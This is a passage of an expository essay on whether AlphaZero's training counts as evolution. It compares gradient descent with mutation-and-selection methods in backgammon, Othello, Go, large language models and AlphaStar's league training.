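The proof shows that blind changes can do what gradient descent does, given enough trials, which removes one common objection to the evolutionary view. It also means that we can't tell from a small change in a network's weights whether someone calculated it or kept it because it passed a test.

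But the two processes work differently. The mutation procedure rejects many changes and restores the old weights, while AlphaZero's training program applies every change it calculates, so it never produces a rejected variant. And because the proof requires only one network, it connects gradient descent to Arthur's cumulative selection, which doesn't require a population, rather than to evolution in Lewontin's sense.

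### What else has the same form

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts natural selection and most learning algorithms into a single equation:

$$\Delta\theta=\mathbf{M}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The left side is the change in whatever is improving, such as the average traits of a species or the weights of a network. The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance, or how much a small change in each trait or weight would improve it. The metric $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the force. In natural selection, it describes how much the traits vary and how much they vary together. For example, if every pigeon in a loft has the same tail width, a breeder can't widen the next generation's tails by choosing among them. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes that don't come directly from the force, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$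 is random noise.

AlphaZero's training fits easily into a framework of force, metric, bias and noise. The gradient is the force, the step size is the metric, the penalty on large weights is part of the bias, and drawing stored positions at random adds the noise.

But many other methods fit too. Frank's list of special cases includes Newton's method, which uses a curve's slope and curvature to find its best point, and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. Suppose you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and you toss it once and get heads. A fair coin lands heads half the time and a two-headed coin always does, so the average chance of heads was 0.75. Bayes' rule multiplies your belief in each kind of coin by that coin's chance of heads divided by the average. The fair coin's share falls from 0.5 to 0.33, and the two-headed coin's rises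 to 0.67.

This is the arithmetic of selection, with each share growing according to its success relative to the average. But nothing has reproduced, and the coin hasn't evolved. Since the same arithmetic also describes a belief about a coin, it can't establish on its own that AlphaZero evolves.

Frank accepts this limit on what the law can show. He describes it as a universal mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis, and as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". It starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to separate the causes of change in a population's average:

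$$\Delta\bar{\theta}=\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta)+\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here $w$ is a type's relative fitness, its new share divided by its old one. By this definition, any change in the shares counts as a difference in fitness, whatever caused it. The first term, a covariance, is the part of the change in the average that comes from types gaining or losing share. The second is the part that comes from changes in the types themselves.

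The equation is still useful here because it separates AlphaZero's search from its weight updates. When the search raises the average value of the three moves from 0.18 to 0.32, the moves' values stay the same and only their shares change, so the whole improvement is in the first term. When gradient descent updates the weights, there is only one network and its share is always 1, so the first term is zero and the whole change is in the second. Frank brings gradient descent into the law by letting a population shrink towards a single point and then replacing its variation with a purely geometric measure. This is legitimate mathematics, but it removes the differences between individuals that natural selection acts on.

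### Lewontin's conditions for moves and for networks

Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in success are a stricter test than a shared formula. Whether AlphaZero meets them depends on what we count as the population.

| Condition | Moves in a position | Whole networks |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | All the legal moves, with none ever added | Only one current version at a time |
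| Heredity | Shares reach the next search through the network | Each version is the last one with small changes |
| Differences in success | Better moves gain share | None, since every update goes into use |

Moves come closer to meeting the conditions, but the rules of chess allow only a fixed set in a given position, perhaps thirty, and search cannot add to it. Mutation constantly supplies a species with new variants, and AlphaZero's search has no equivalent. Exploration noise doesn't count as one, because it only shifts probability at random among the legal moves.

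The search doesn't eliminate moves either. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines, one that pays out 60% of the time and one that pays out 40%. The worse machine's share of plays roughly halves each time the number of simulations quadruples, but the search never stops trying it.

Heredity among moves also differs from heredity among organisms. Castling is the same move in every game because the rules define it, not because one instance copied another. Castling's share passes from one search to the next through a network that uses the same weights for every position. Training on one position therefore changes the probabilities of moves in others, whereas breeding pigeons for wide tails doesn't widen the tails of sparrows.

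This spillover matters because AlphaZero rarely selects among the same moves twice. Even if all its chess training games had run to the maximum length, they would have contained only about 23 billion positions, a tiny fraction of those possible. Openings recur often, so the compounding in the three-move example could happen there. In most later positions the search runs only once, so there is no next generation. AlphaZero plays those positions well because its network generalises from others, and the replicator equation doesn't describe that generalisation.

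Whole networks don't meet the requirement for differences in success, because each new version of AlphaZero automatically replaces the old one, so no version leaves more successors than a rival. AlphaGo Zero did add a test of success by playing the new network against the best so far, but the test only ever compared two networks, and gradient descent had produced the new one. The stored games don't compete either, since the system discards the oldest first, however good they are. A population of networks with several lines of descent would require training many at once, which AlphaZero's engineers didn't do.

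AlphaZero's networks also inherit in a way unlike ordinary genetics. The network ordinarily improves by putting what the search works out during a game into the weights of the next version, so AlphaZero passes on what it learned in its lifetime. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, and clear cases are rare in animals. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, discusses one candidate, a 2014 experiment in which Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler taught mice to fear an odour and reported that the fear passed through sperm to the animals' children and grandchildren. Godfrey-Smith finds this remarkable, if it holds up.

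### Whether thinking ahead is trial and error

Someone who thinks AlphaZero evolves could answer that Lewontin's conditions are the wrong test, because what matters is trial and error, wherever it occurs, and thinking ahead is trial and error in the head.

Campbell, who proposed blind variation and selective retention, held a very general version of this view. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue for it by elimination in *Variations in Variation and Selection*. They argue that if a process regularly meets a requirement that nothing forces it to meet, luck can't explain its success. Guidance could, but the guidance must itself come from luck or earlier selection, so regular success ultimately depends on selection. They apply this to things as simple as gravel, which ends up at the sides of a road because passing tyres keep moving the stones that land anywhere else. *Universal Selection Theory*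 quotes Campbell making a similar point about knowledge, that going beyond what we already know requires "fumbling in the dark", since otherwise we would know it already.

The argument fits AlphaZero's policy unusually well. The policy guides the search towards promising moves, but it learned to do so from earlier searches, and the earliest of those started from random weights. The guidance therefore does trace back to blind trial and error.

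The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (2001) extends the argument to creative work, defending the idea that works of genius are ultimately the products of "a cascade of generate-and-test algorithms". A mind can search faster than natural selection because it exploits the results of earlier searches. Dennett calls these results cranes, in contrast to skyhooks, which would be miracles. He doesn't believe Picasso's claim to find without searching, having seen dozens of Picasso's drawings on a single theme.

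Dennett also offers a test for who deserves credit for a result. In his example, Dr Frankenstein builds a robot called Spakesheare, which writes a play. If Frankenstein stored the finished play in its memory, Frankenstein is the author. If he gave it only a stock of memories and an urge to write, and it generated and discarded ideas until it had a play, most of the design work took place inside the robot. By this test, engineers did the design work for AlphaZero's learning method, while the design work for its moves took place during self-play.

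Dennett, as Godfrey-Smith summarises him, sorts creatures by where their trial and error takes place. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures also try out actions and repeat the ones that work. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions in their heads first and so can reject bad ones before acting. AlphaZero's search looks like a clear case of Popperian testing. It tries a move on an imaginary board, and the value estimate stands in for the result of a real game. Campbell called this kind of internal stand-in a "vicarious selector", a term the Principia Cybernetica Web lists among the basic ideas of his framework.

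Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection comes first in the history of life, but denies that all learning is selection. In classical conditioning, a dog that often hears a bell before food comes to expect food when the bell rings. The pattern in its experience changes its expectations directly, without the dog trying out different responses and keeping the ones that are rewarded. Biologists used to call such processes "instructive", as opposed to selective. They are very common in animals, and even a worm with 302 neurons can learn this way.

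Gradient descent is instructive in this sense, because the training program calculates each change from the error without trying out any alternatives.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks that Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly, by counting any animal that uses information to filter its behaviour before acting. Conditioning alone would then be enough. Godfrey-Smith argues that the process remains one of variation and selection only if something inside the animal assesses the consequences of an action. AlphaZero counts as Popperian when it searches, because the search examines where moves lead. The policy on its own is a filter that makes some moves more likely without examining their consequences, so a version that played the policy's most probable move without searching would not count.

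The remaining question is whether the search's candidates are blind, and the two sides often mean different things by "blind". Simonton's current definition is close to Campbell's "unjustified", but makes blindness a matter of degree, depending on how much the creator already knows about an idea's usefulness. James Watson was partly blind in this sense when he fitted together molecular models of the four DNA bases. He knew that one of four possible arrangements had to work, so each had a one-in-four chance of being right. A mathematician using the quadratic formula isn't blind at all, because the formula is certain to give the right answer.

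Almost any search is partly blind by this definition, and Simonton acknowledges that the theory can therefore look like a tautology. He also shows that an idea can be equally guided and blind, as when its creator has only an informed hunch. This fairly describes the candidate moves from a trained policy.

Biologists call variation blind when variants arise without regard to whether they will succeed. By that definition, how far AlphaZero's training is blind variation and selection changes as training proceeds. AlphaZero's first policy comes from random weights, so the moves it favours are no better than the others. Variation among candidate moves is therefore blind at first, and almost all of the improvement comes from selection by the search. As the policy improves, it directs the search towards moves that are likely to succeed, and selection accounts for less of the improvement. Even late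 in training, however, a quarter of the prior at the root is still noise.

The weight updates, by contrast, are directed from the first step. Bickhard and Campbell's argument doesn't change this, because it is about where guidance comes from, and a process that arose through trial and error need not work that way now. A pocket calculator doesn't add by guessing, even if engineers reached its design through many failed attempts.

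Gradient descent is directed, but like natural selection, it has no foresight. Neither process selects a change based on whether it will lead to a better result a thousand steps later.

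## Evolved players against gradient-trained players

Gradient descent is the part of AlphaZero's training least like evolution. Several researchers have kept the self-play but replaced gradient descent with random mutation and selection of the weights. The best-known attempt, in backgammon, started a dispute about how much of a self-taught player's skill comes from its learning rule and how much from self-play.

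### How TD-Gammon learned

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program built at IBM. Its first networks, from 1992, started with random weights and learned through self-play. Tesauro later added hand-crafted features and a search several moves deep, and the program became one of the best players in the world.

"TD" stands for temporal difference, the gap between a network's values for two successive positions. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2 for White and, one move later, gives the new position 0.5. The later estimate is probably better, because it is closer to the end of the game. The training program therefore moves the earlier value a little towards 0.5. After the last move, it uses the actual result in place of the later estimate. In the simplest version, each weight $w_i$ changes by

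$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\,[v(x')-v(x)]\,\frac{\partial v(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two positions, $v$ is the value and $\alpha$ is the step size. The last factor measures how much a small change in that weight would change the earlier value. AlphaZero skips the intermediate estimates and moves every position's value towards the final result, but both methods are forms of gradient descent.

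### Replacing the gradient with mutation

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that temporal-difference learning contributed little to TD-Gammon's success. To test this, they trained a network like Tesauro's with about the weakest learning method they could find. The network had 20 hidden units (intermediate sums between its inputs and its output) and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. Each generation had three steps.

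1. Copy the current champion and add a random number, typically about 0.05 in size, to every weight.
2. Play the champion against this mutated challenger in pairs of games, using the same dice rolls with the sides swapped.
3. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move each of the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

After 10,000 generations the challenger had to win five games out of six, and after 70,000 it had to win seven out of eight.

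At first, Pollack and Blair replaced the champion with any challenger that won. The networks improved quickly and then got worse, because backgammon involves so much luck that a weak challenger could win a short match. They named this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months. Under the 5% rule, a win changes a typical weight by only about 0.0025, so a lucky challenger does little damage.

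The mutations are blind, and unlike AlphaZero's training, this procedure meets Lewontin's conditions for whole networks, if we accept a population of two.

After 100,000 generations, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Successful challengers became more common as the champion improved, although Pollack and Blair had expected them to become rarer. Small changes to a good network mostly produce other good networks, which can exploit each other's slightly different moves.

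The method was sensitive to its settings. Of ten repeat runs with the same schedule, only one produced a competitive player. When the test instead became stricter only after challengers were winning more than 15% of the time, all ten runs succeeded, although none quite matched the original player.

### The fixed-opponent control

Pollack and Blair credited their player's success to coevolution, in which each party's success depends on others that are also changing. They tested this by giving the learner a fixed opponent. The champion and its challenger each played this opponent with the same dice, and the champion's weights changed only if it lost every game and the challenger won every game. They used three opponents, taken from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the original run.

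The learner improved quickly against the weakest opponent until it was winning most games, then slowed. It improved very slowly against the strongest opponent until it could win a reasonable share of games. A fourth version, which used the current champion as the opponent, outperformed all three. An opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%, where a game is most informative.

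They also credited backgammon itself. They took positions from games between copies of their best network and played each one out 200 times with different dice rolls. As long as the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85%, so the players could learn from nearly every move. In many other games, an early blunder makes the rest of the game hopeless. The dice also force the players into varied positions, which helps prevent self-play from stagnating.

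The control supports the claim about coevolution, at least for this learner. But it varied only the opponent and used the same mutation rule throughout, so it doesn't show how much temporal-difference learning contributed to TD-Gammon. To judge that contribution, Pollack and Blair relied on their belief that a player winning 40 to 45% of its games against Pubeval was about as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks, which nobody had tested against Pubeval.

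### Tesauro's reply

Tesauro (1998) ran the missing test in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, with 10,000 games for each of the old networks.

| Network | Learning rule | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Pollack and Blair, 20 hidden units | Mutation | about 40%, at best 45% |
| Tesauro's repeat of their experiment | Mutation | 41% at best |
| Tesauro 1992, 10 hidden units | Temporal differences | 50.7% |
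| Tesauro 1992, 20 hidden units | Temporal differences | 55.7% |
| Tesauro 1992, 40 hidden units | Temporal differences | 60.2% |

The fair comparison is between the networks with 20 hidden units. Tesauro estimates the gap at 400 to 550 points on the tournament rating scale, where about 400 points separate an average player from a world-class one.

Tesauro also proposed an explanation for why the mutated networks didn't beat Pubeval. Pubeval is linear, which means that it scores a position by adding up a fixed amount for what stands on each point of the board. A linear program can't give extra credit for a combination, such as six blocked points in a row, which no opposing piece can jump. A network with hidden units can, so it ought to beat Pubeval if its training finds such patterns. In Tesauro's repeat of the experiment, however, the weights were still very small when progress stopped.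 A hidden unit responds along an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero, so a network with small weights does little more than add up its inputs.

Tesauro's reply refutes the claim that mutation and gradient training reached similar levels. With nearly the same network and the same use of self-play, the gradient-trained player was much stronger, so the learning rule mattered. But Pollack and Blair showed that self-play with blind mutation can produce a decent player from scratch, a result Tesauro called surprising. They also wrote that mutation was obviously not as good as reinforcement learning in general. Tesauro's explanation of why the mutated networks stalled remained a hypothesis, as he acknowledged.

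Evolution can produce stronger backgammon players than these. In *GP-Gammon*, Azaria and Sipper (2005) evolved small computer programs instead of network weights, and the best won 62.4% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. Programs that learned by playing each other did better than programs with a fixed teacher, which agrees with Pollack and Blair's control. But Sipper, Azaria and colleagues acknowledge in *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond* that they had first "imbued" the process with human intelligence.

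### Othello and small-board Go

Simon Lucas and Thomas Runarsson compared the two learning rules in games without dice. Their players used a weighted piece counter, which has one weight for each square. It adds the weights of the squares Black occupies and subtracts the weights of the squares White occupies. The player chooses the move that leads to the best total.

In *Coevolution versus self-play temporal difference learning for acquiring position evaluation*, Runarsson and Lucas (2005) found that temporal difference learning was faster in small-board Go and usually reached a higher level of play, but that coevolution did better in the end with the right settings. They attribute this to coevolution's varied population of opponents, since a self-play learner plays only itself. Lucas and Runarsson found the same pattern in Othello, where coevolution overtook temporal difference learning only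 with a rule like Pollack and Blair's, which moves the parent part of the way towards its best offspring.

Coevolution needed millions of games to get ahead, and it did so with just 64 weights. Lucas notes in *Investigating Learning Rates for Evolution and Temporal Difference Learning* that the best entries in an online Othello contest had up to about 15,000 weights and had all learned by temporal differences. Evolution did help one of them, the winner of a 2006 competition, which improved slightly through mutation after that training.

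Later researchers found that the better method depends on the measure of strength. Jaśkowski, Szubert and Liskowski (2014), in *Multi-Criteria Comparison of Coevolution and Temporal Difference Learning on Othello*, gave each method two million training games and repeated the training 100 times.

| Test | Coevolution | Temporal differences |
|---|---|---|
| Score against random piece counters | 87.0% | 87.3% |
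| Score against a hand-made piece counter | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| Score against each other | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The coevolved players and those trained by temporal differences have equal scores in the first row, but the coevolved players did better against very weak opponents and much worse against strong ones. They won nearly 98% of games against the weakest group, compared with 94% for the others. The training probably explains part of this, since half of each coevolved player's fitness came from games against random piece counters, which selected for skill against such opponents.

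*On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning* (Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2013) reports the same effect with larger Othello players. Evolution against one fixed program produced the best results against that program, but the best players against unfamiliar opponents came from a hybrid, in which temporal difference learning adjusted the weights within games and coevolution selected among players. *Evolving small-board Go players using coevolutionary temporal difference learning with archives* (Krawiec, Jaśkowski and Szubert) reports that a similar hybrid that also kept an archive of earlier players did best in small-board Go.

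### How much a learner gets from one game

Lucas tried to explain why coevolution is so slow by calculating the most information each method could get from a game. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose ten players meet in a league, each pair plays twice, and the winner becomes the next parent. Choosing one player out of ten provides at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits of information. The league takes 90 games, so selection provides at most 0.037 bits per game. The maximum is 0.5 bits per game with two players and 0.006 with thirty.

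A temporal-difference learner uses the moves within a game as well as the result. An Othello game has about 60 moves, with about seven legal choices each time, and Lucas calculates that the learner can gain at most about 166 bits of information per game. If it used only the final win, draw or loss, the limit would be 1.6 bits.

The figure of 166 bits is far too high, as Lucas acknowledges. It counts every move as new information, although most moves reveal little about good play. At the start of training, the network only learns to give successive positions similar, meaningless values.

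Lucas tested the limits on an invented game in which players take turns to occupy 64 squares. Half the squares contain treasure, but the players learn only who won. According to Lucas's summary table, temporal difference learning found the best strategy after 107 games on average, and coevolution with two players took 724. The article's text gives 115 and 1,500 instead. With ten players, coevolution took 5,223. The limits ranked the methods correctly but greatly overstated the gap between them. When Lucas removed the updates within games, so that temporal difference learning also had only the final result to learn from, it still needed only 170 games.

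The gradient learner's advantage therefore comes only partly from the extra information. It also makes better use of the result, because it can calculate how each weight affected the values it gave. Pollack and Blair's method changes 3,980 weights at once and then tests only whether the changed player wins. If it does, the champion's weights move towards all the changes, and only many more matches can separate the harmful changes from the helpful ones. Szubert and colleagues likewise write that evolution cannot calculate a separate correction for each parameter.

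This worsens as the number of weights grows. With $d$ weights, a step in a random direction typically gets only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as far along the gradient as a step of the same length taken straight along it. That fraction is about 1/63 for 3,980 weights and 1/32,000 for a billion.

AlphaZero is even further from a mutation method than TD-Gammon was, because its network also learns from the search's preferences at every position.

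### Evolution strategies for large networks

Since 2025, several teams have trained large language models with evolution strategies, which descend from the methods above. These models are text-producing networks with billions of weights, so by the earlier reasoning mutation should be hopeless for them.

1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the weights of each.
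2. Score every copy on a set of tasks. Convert each score to $Z_n$, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average.
3. Change the original weights $\theta$ by $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_n Z_n\varepsilon_n$, then discard the copies.

Suppose three copies score 20%, 30% and 40%, so that their $Z$ values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the noise added to one weight was 0.5, −1 and 1.5 respectively, the sum of noise times $Z$ is positive and the weight goes up. Better copies have more influence on a single successor, but no copy replaces the current player outright, as under Pollack and Blair's 5% rule.

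Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested evolution strategies on seven models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 copies of each model per step. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for GRPO, a standard gradient method. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then makes the answers that scored above average more likely.

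Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this lead in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They tested two models on four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown.

| Model | Evolution, Qiu | GRPO, Qiu | Evolution, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
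| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Most of the disagreement is about GRPO, which worked far better in Abdi and colleagues' experiments than in Qiu and colleagues'. The large lead that Qiu and colleagues reported is therefore probably due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline. On a newer model with four billion weights, however, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies ahead on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods seem roughly equal on problems of this kind.

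The two methods reach that level in very different ways. Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, and that most of this movement was a random walk with no effect on the task. Their formula for such a walk gives a squared distance of $\alpha^2dT/N$ after $T$ steps. With their settings and four billion weights, it predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all of the movement was random.

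The drift may be harmful. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO-trained model's score rose slightly. Abdi and colleagues saw a drop of about 10% on an unrelated test. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that large movement itself causes forgetting and attribute the forgetting to overfitting to small training sets.

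### Whether this changes the picture

Tesauro wondered in 1998 whether several thousand weights were too many to evolve by random mutation. The recent results show that random mutation can improve a model with billions of weights, at least when gradient descent has already trained it on human text. These models also learned from fixed questions, without an opponent.

The kind of feedback helps to explain why evolution strategies do so well here. GRPO gets one score for a whole answer and gives every word the same credit, so it loses much of the advantage TD-Gammon got from learning at every move. When the feedback is richer, mutation again needs much more computation than gradient descent. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used evolution to train a small language model from scratch to predict the next character, a task where a gradient learner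 can correct an error at every character. With 1,048,576 copies per step, their model reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, slightly better than the 3.58 of a gradient-trained network of a different design. But it used about 180 times as much computing time, and small populations did much worse. AlphaZero's feedback is also rich, so replacing its gradient descent with mutation would probably require much more computation too.

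Evolution strategies are also closer to gradient descent than their name suggests. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions and with small enough noise, the strategies' average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows. This extends the kind of equivalence that Whitelam and colleagues found for single mutations. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) analyse Sarkar and colleagues' method as following a smoothed version of the gradient, and use the analysis to build a variant that scores each random direction once instead of twice. The variant did better in 11 of 14 tests on models with up to 14 billion weights. The variation is still blind, but averaging over many copies recovers some of the direction that gradient descent calculates.

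The learning rule affects behaviour as well as the computation needed for training. Ba and colleagues found that GRPO improved a model's first answer more than evolution strategies did, but evolution strategies did more to raise the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 or 32 attempts. GRPO training on school mathematics usually lowered that chance, because the model concentrated on fewer kinds of answer. Jaśkowski and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where the strategies from 100 runs of temporal-difference learning fell into four tight groups and the coevolved ones were much more varied.

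## Learning against an opponent that also improves

Self-play most resembles coevolution in that success depends on an opponent that is also improving. A gazelle has to outrun the local cheetahs rather than reach a fixed speed, and natural selection makes the cheetahs faster too. Similarly, AlphaZero gets a reward of 1 for a win against any opponent, and its opponent is always the latest version of the same network. Early in training, a player might win by taking a queen that the other side left undefended. Once the network learns to guard its queen, both sides do so, and these easy wins disappear.

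Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis. Organisms have to keep evolving just to maintain their relative fitness, as Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Red Queen*. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

When the opponent also improves, difficulty rises with the learner's skill without anyone adjusting it. In the backgammon experiment, the learner learned more from an equal opponent than from any fixed one. But the results of these games no longer measure progress. AlphaZero's average score against itself is always zero, because every win for one side is a loss for the other, and even beating an earlier version is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

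### Winning without improving

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each version only to beat the one before it.

| Version | Always plays | Against the previous version | Against the version before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | | |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Loses |
| 5 | Paper | Wins | Loses |

Every version beats its predecessor, yet version 4 is identical to version 1. If each version won 90% of its games against the previous one, a rating based only on those games would rise by about 380 Elo points per version. Version 30 would be rated about 11,000 points above version 1 without being any better. Tian and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their rebuilt AlphaZero, when a rating based on games against the previous version kept rising while the network got weaker.

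Fictitious play, a remedy from 1951, trains each new version against an even mixture of all the earlier ones. If the first version plays rock, and the program switches whenever two choices are equally good, the next two versions play paper and the next three play scissors. After that, the choice changes every three versions. Of the first 30 versions, 10 play rock, 11 play paper and 9 play scissors.

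Each version is still easy to beat on its own, but a player who picks one of the 30 at random for each game is very hard to exploit, because the best reply gains only one extra win in 30 games. The mixture is approaching a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time.

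Pollack and Blair warned of a different failure, in which a learner that plays only itself repeats the same narrow range of games and never finds out what it is missing. It can settle into a "mediocre stable state" of continual draws, or of cooperation that looks like competition. They compared this to a classroom where the student gets every answer right and so rewards the teacher for not asking harder questions. Backgammon's dice help prevent this failure, and in chess, AlphaZero's exploration noise and its random choice among moves early in training games probably have a similar effect.

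In a 1979 paper on arms races between and within species, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs listed four ways such a race can end.

1. One lineage drives the other to extinction.
2. One lineage reaches its optimum and so prevents the other from reaching its own.
3. Both reach a mutual local optimum, as flowers and bees may have done.
4. The race has no stable end and goes round in cycles.

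Extinction and a one-sided optimum require two separate lineages. In AlphaZero, the same network plays both sides, so anything it learns as White is also available to it as Black. The remaining possible outcomes are cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a mutual local optimum. That optimum could be perfect play or a mediocre stable state, and we can't tell which just from seeing that the network has stopped changing.

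### Why one lineage is enough for some games

Playing strength in chess is mostly transitive: if a grandmaster beats a club player and the club player beats a beginner, the grandmaster also beats the beginner. Rock-paper-scissors is entirely cyclic, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy combine the two in the shape of a spinning top. Each possible strategy is a point inside the shape, and its height is its strength. The width at each height depends on how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The few strategies at the bottom lose to almost everything. The middle is wide because mediocre players can have many different styles, each of which beats some others. The shape narrows again towards perfect play, where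 style matters little.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games such as Go have very long cycles of strategies at middling levels of skill, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy encodes an identity number in the order in which it places its first stones. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table agreed in advance, and the one listed as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so it can contain a huge cycle. No person would play like this, though, and the proof doesn't show that sensible play has long cycles. The paper's claim that cycles shrink among the strongest strategies is a hypothesis, supported by experiments.

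The shape determines how many opponents a learner needs. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and D beats all three. A learner that only has to beat its predecessor can cycle through A, B and C forever, but one that has to beat all three at once must find D. Czarnecki and colleagues proved a general version of this for games whose strategies fall into neat layers of strength. A learner that has to beat everyone in its population will keep improving if the population is at least as large as the relevant layer. The layers get smaller higher up, so a smaller population is enough there.

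"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" reports tests of how population size affects learning, using samples of players from nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. Most samples contained about 1,000 players, which were search programs of varying depth. A simulated learner began with a population of the weakest players, then repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, the population reached the strongest players in almost every game. No population was large enough in an artificial game made only of cycles, while a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

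This would explain why AlphaZero succeeds with a single lineage. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that search, a suitable network structure and imitation learning all start a program at a higher skill level, where there are fewer cycles to get stuck in. AlphaZero had search and a suitable network structure.

But this is an explanation after the fact. Nobody can measure the width of chess without going through the whole game tree, and Czarnecki and colleagues worked backwards from the training methods that succeeded to estimate where earlier systems had started. The top also does not narrow to a single point. Even on the 3 × 3 Go board, the strongest group contained several styles, and self-play programs for full-sized Go still have weaknesses that a specialised opponent can exploit.

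### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a computer game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. It has no single best strategy. A player who invests in the economy may lose to an early attack, an early attack may fail against a solid defence, and a player who builds a solid defence may fall behind one who invests in the economy.

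DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, trained in a league of many players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the final version in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. These networks already ranked above 84% of human players. Twelve learners then started from them and continued with reinforcement learning.

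| Role | Learners | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past players that still cause trouble | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Main agents | Each time the league saves a copy |
| League exploiters | 6 | All past players | A 25% chance each time the league saves a copy |

The main agents, one for each of the game's three races, later played against people. The main exploiters look for weaknesses in them, and the league exploiters look for strategies that no other player in the league can beat. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. If it finds one trick that works, the league saves a copy with fixed weights, and the main agents have to learn to beat that copy. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 players.

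The league matches the main agents more often with past opponents they struggle to beat, because most old players are too easy. If $x$ is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the league picks that opponent with probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $p$ controls how strongly it favours hard ones. Suppose an agent beats three old players 95%, 60% and 30% of the time. With $p = 1$, their weights are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.7, so the agent plays them in 4%, 35% and 61% of these games.

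In a smaller experiment without exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues compared ordinary self-play with a mixture of self-play and games against hard past opponents. Self-play produced players almost as strong, with an Elo rating of 1,519 against 1,540 for the mixture. But the self-play learner forgot more, and its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that kept playing old opponents. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

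The full league contained many cycles, but few were among main agents alone. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, the researchers found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 with only main agents. Exploiters outnumber main agents, which explains some of the difference but not most of it. Under the league's rules for saving copies, main agents should make up at most about a third of the players, and so at most about one in 27 groups of three. If cycles were spread evenly, that could still mean over 100,000 cycles among main agents alone.

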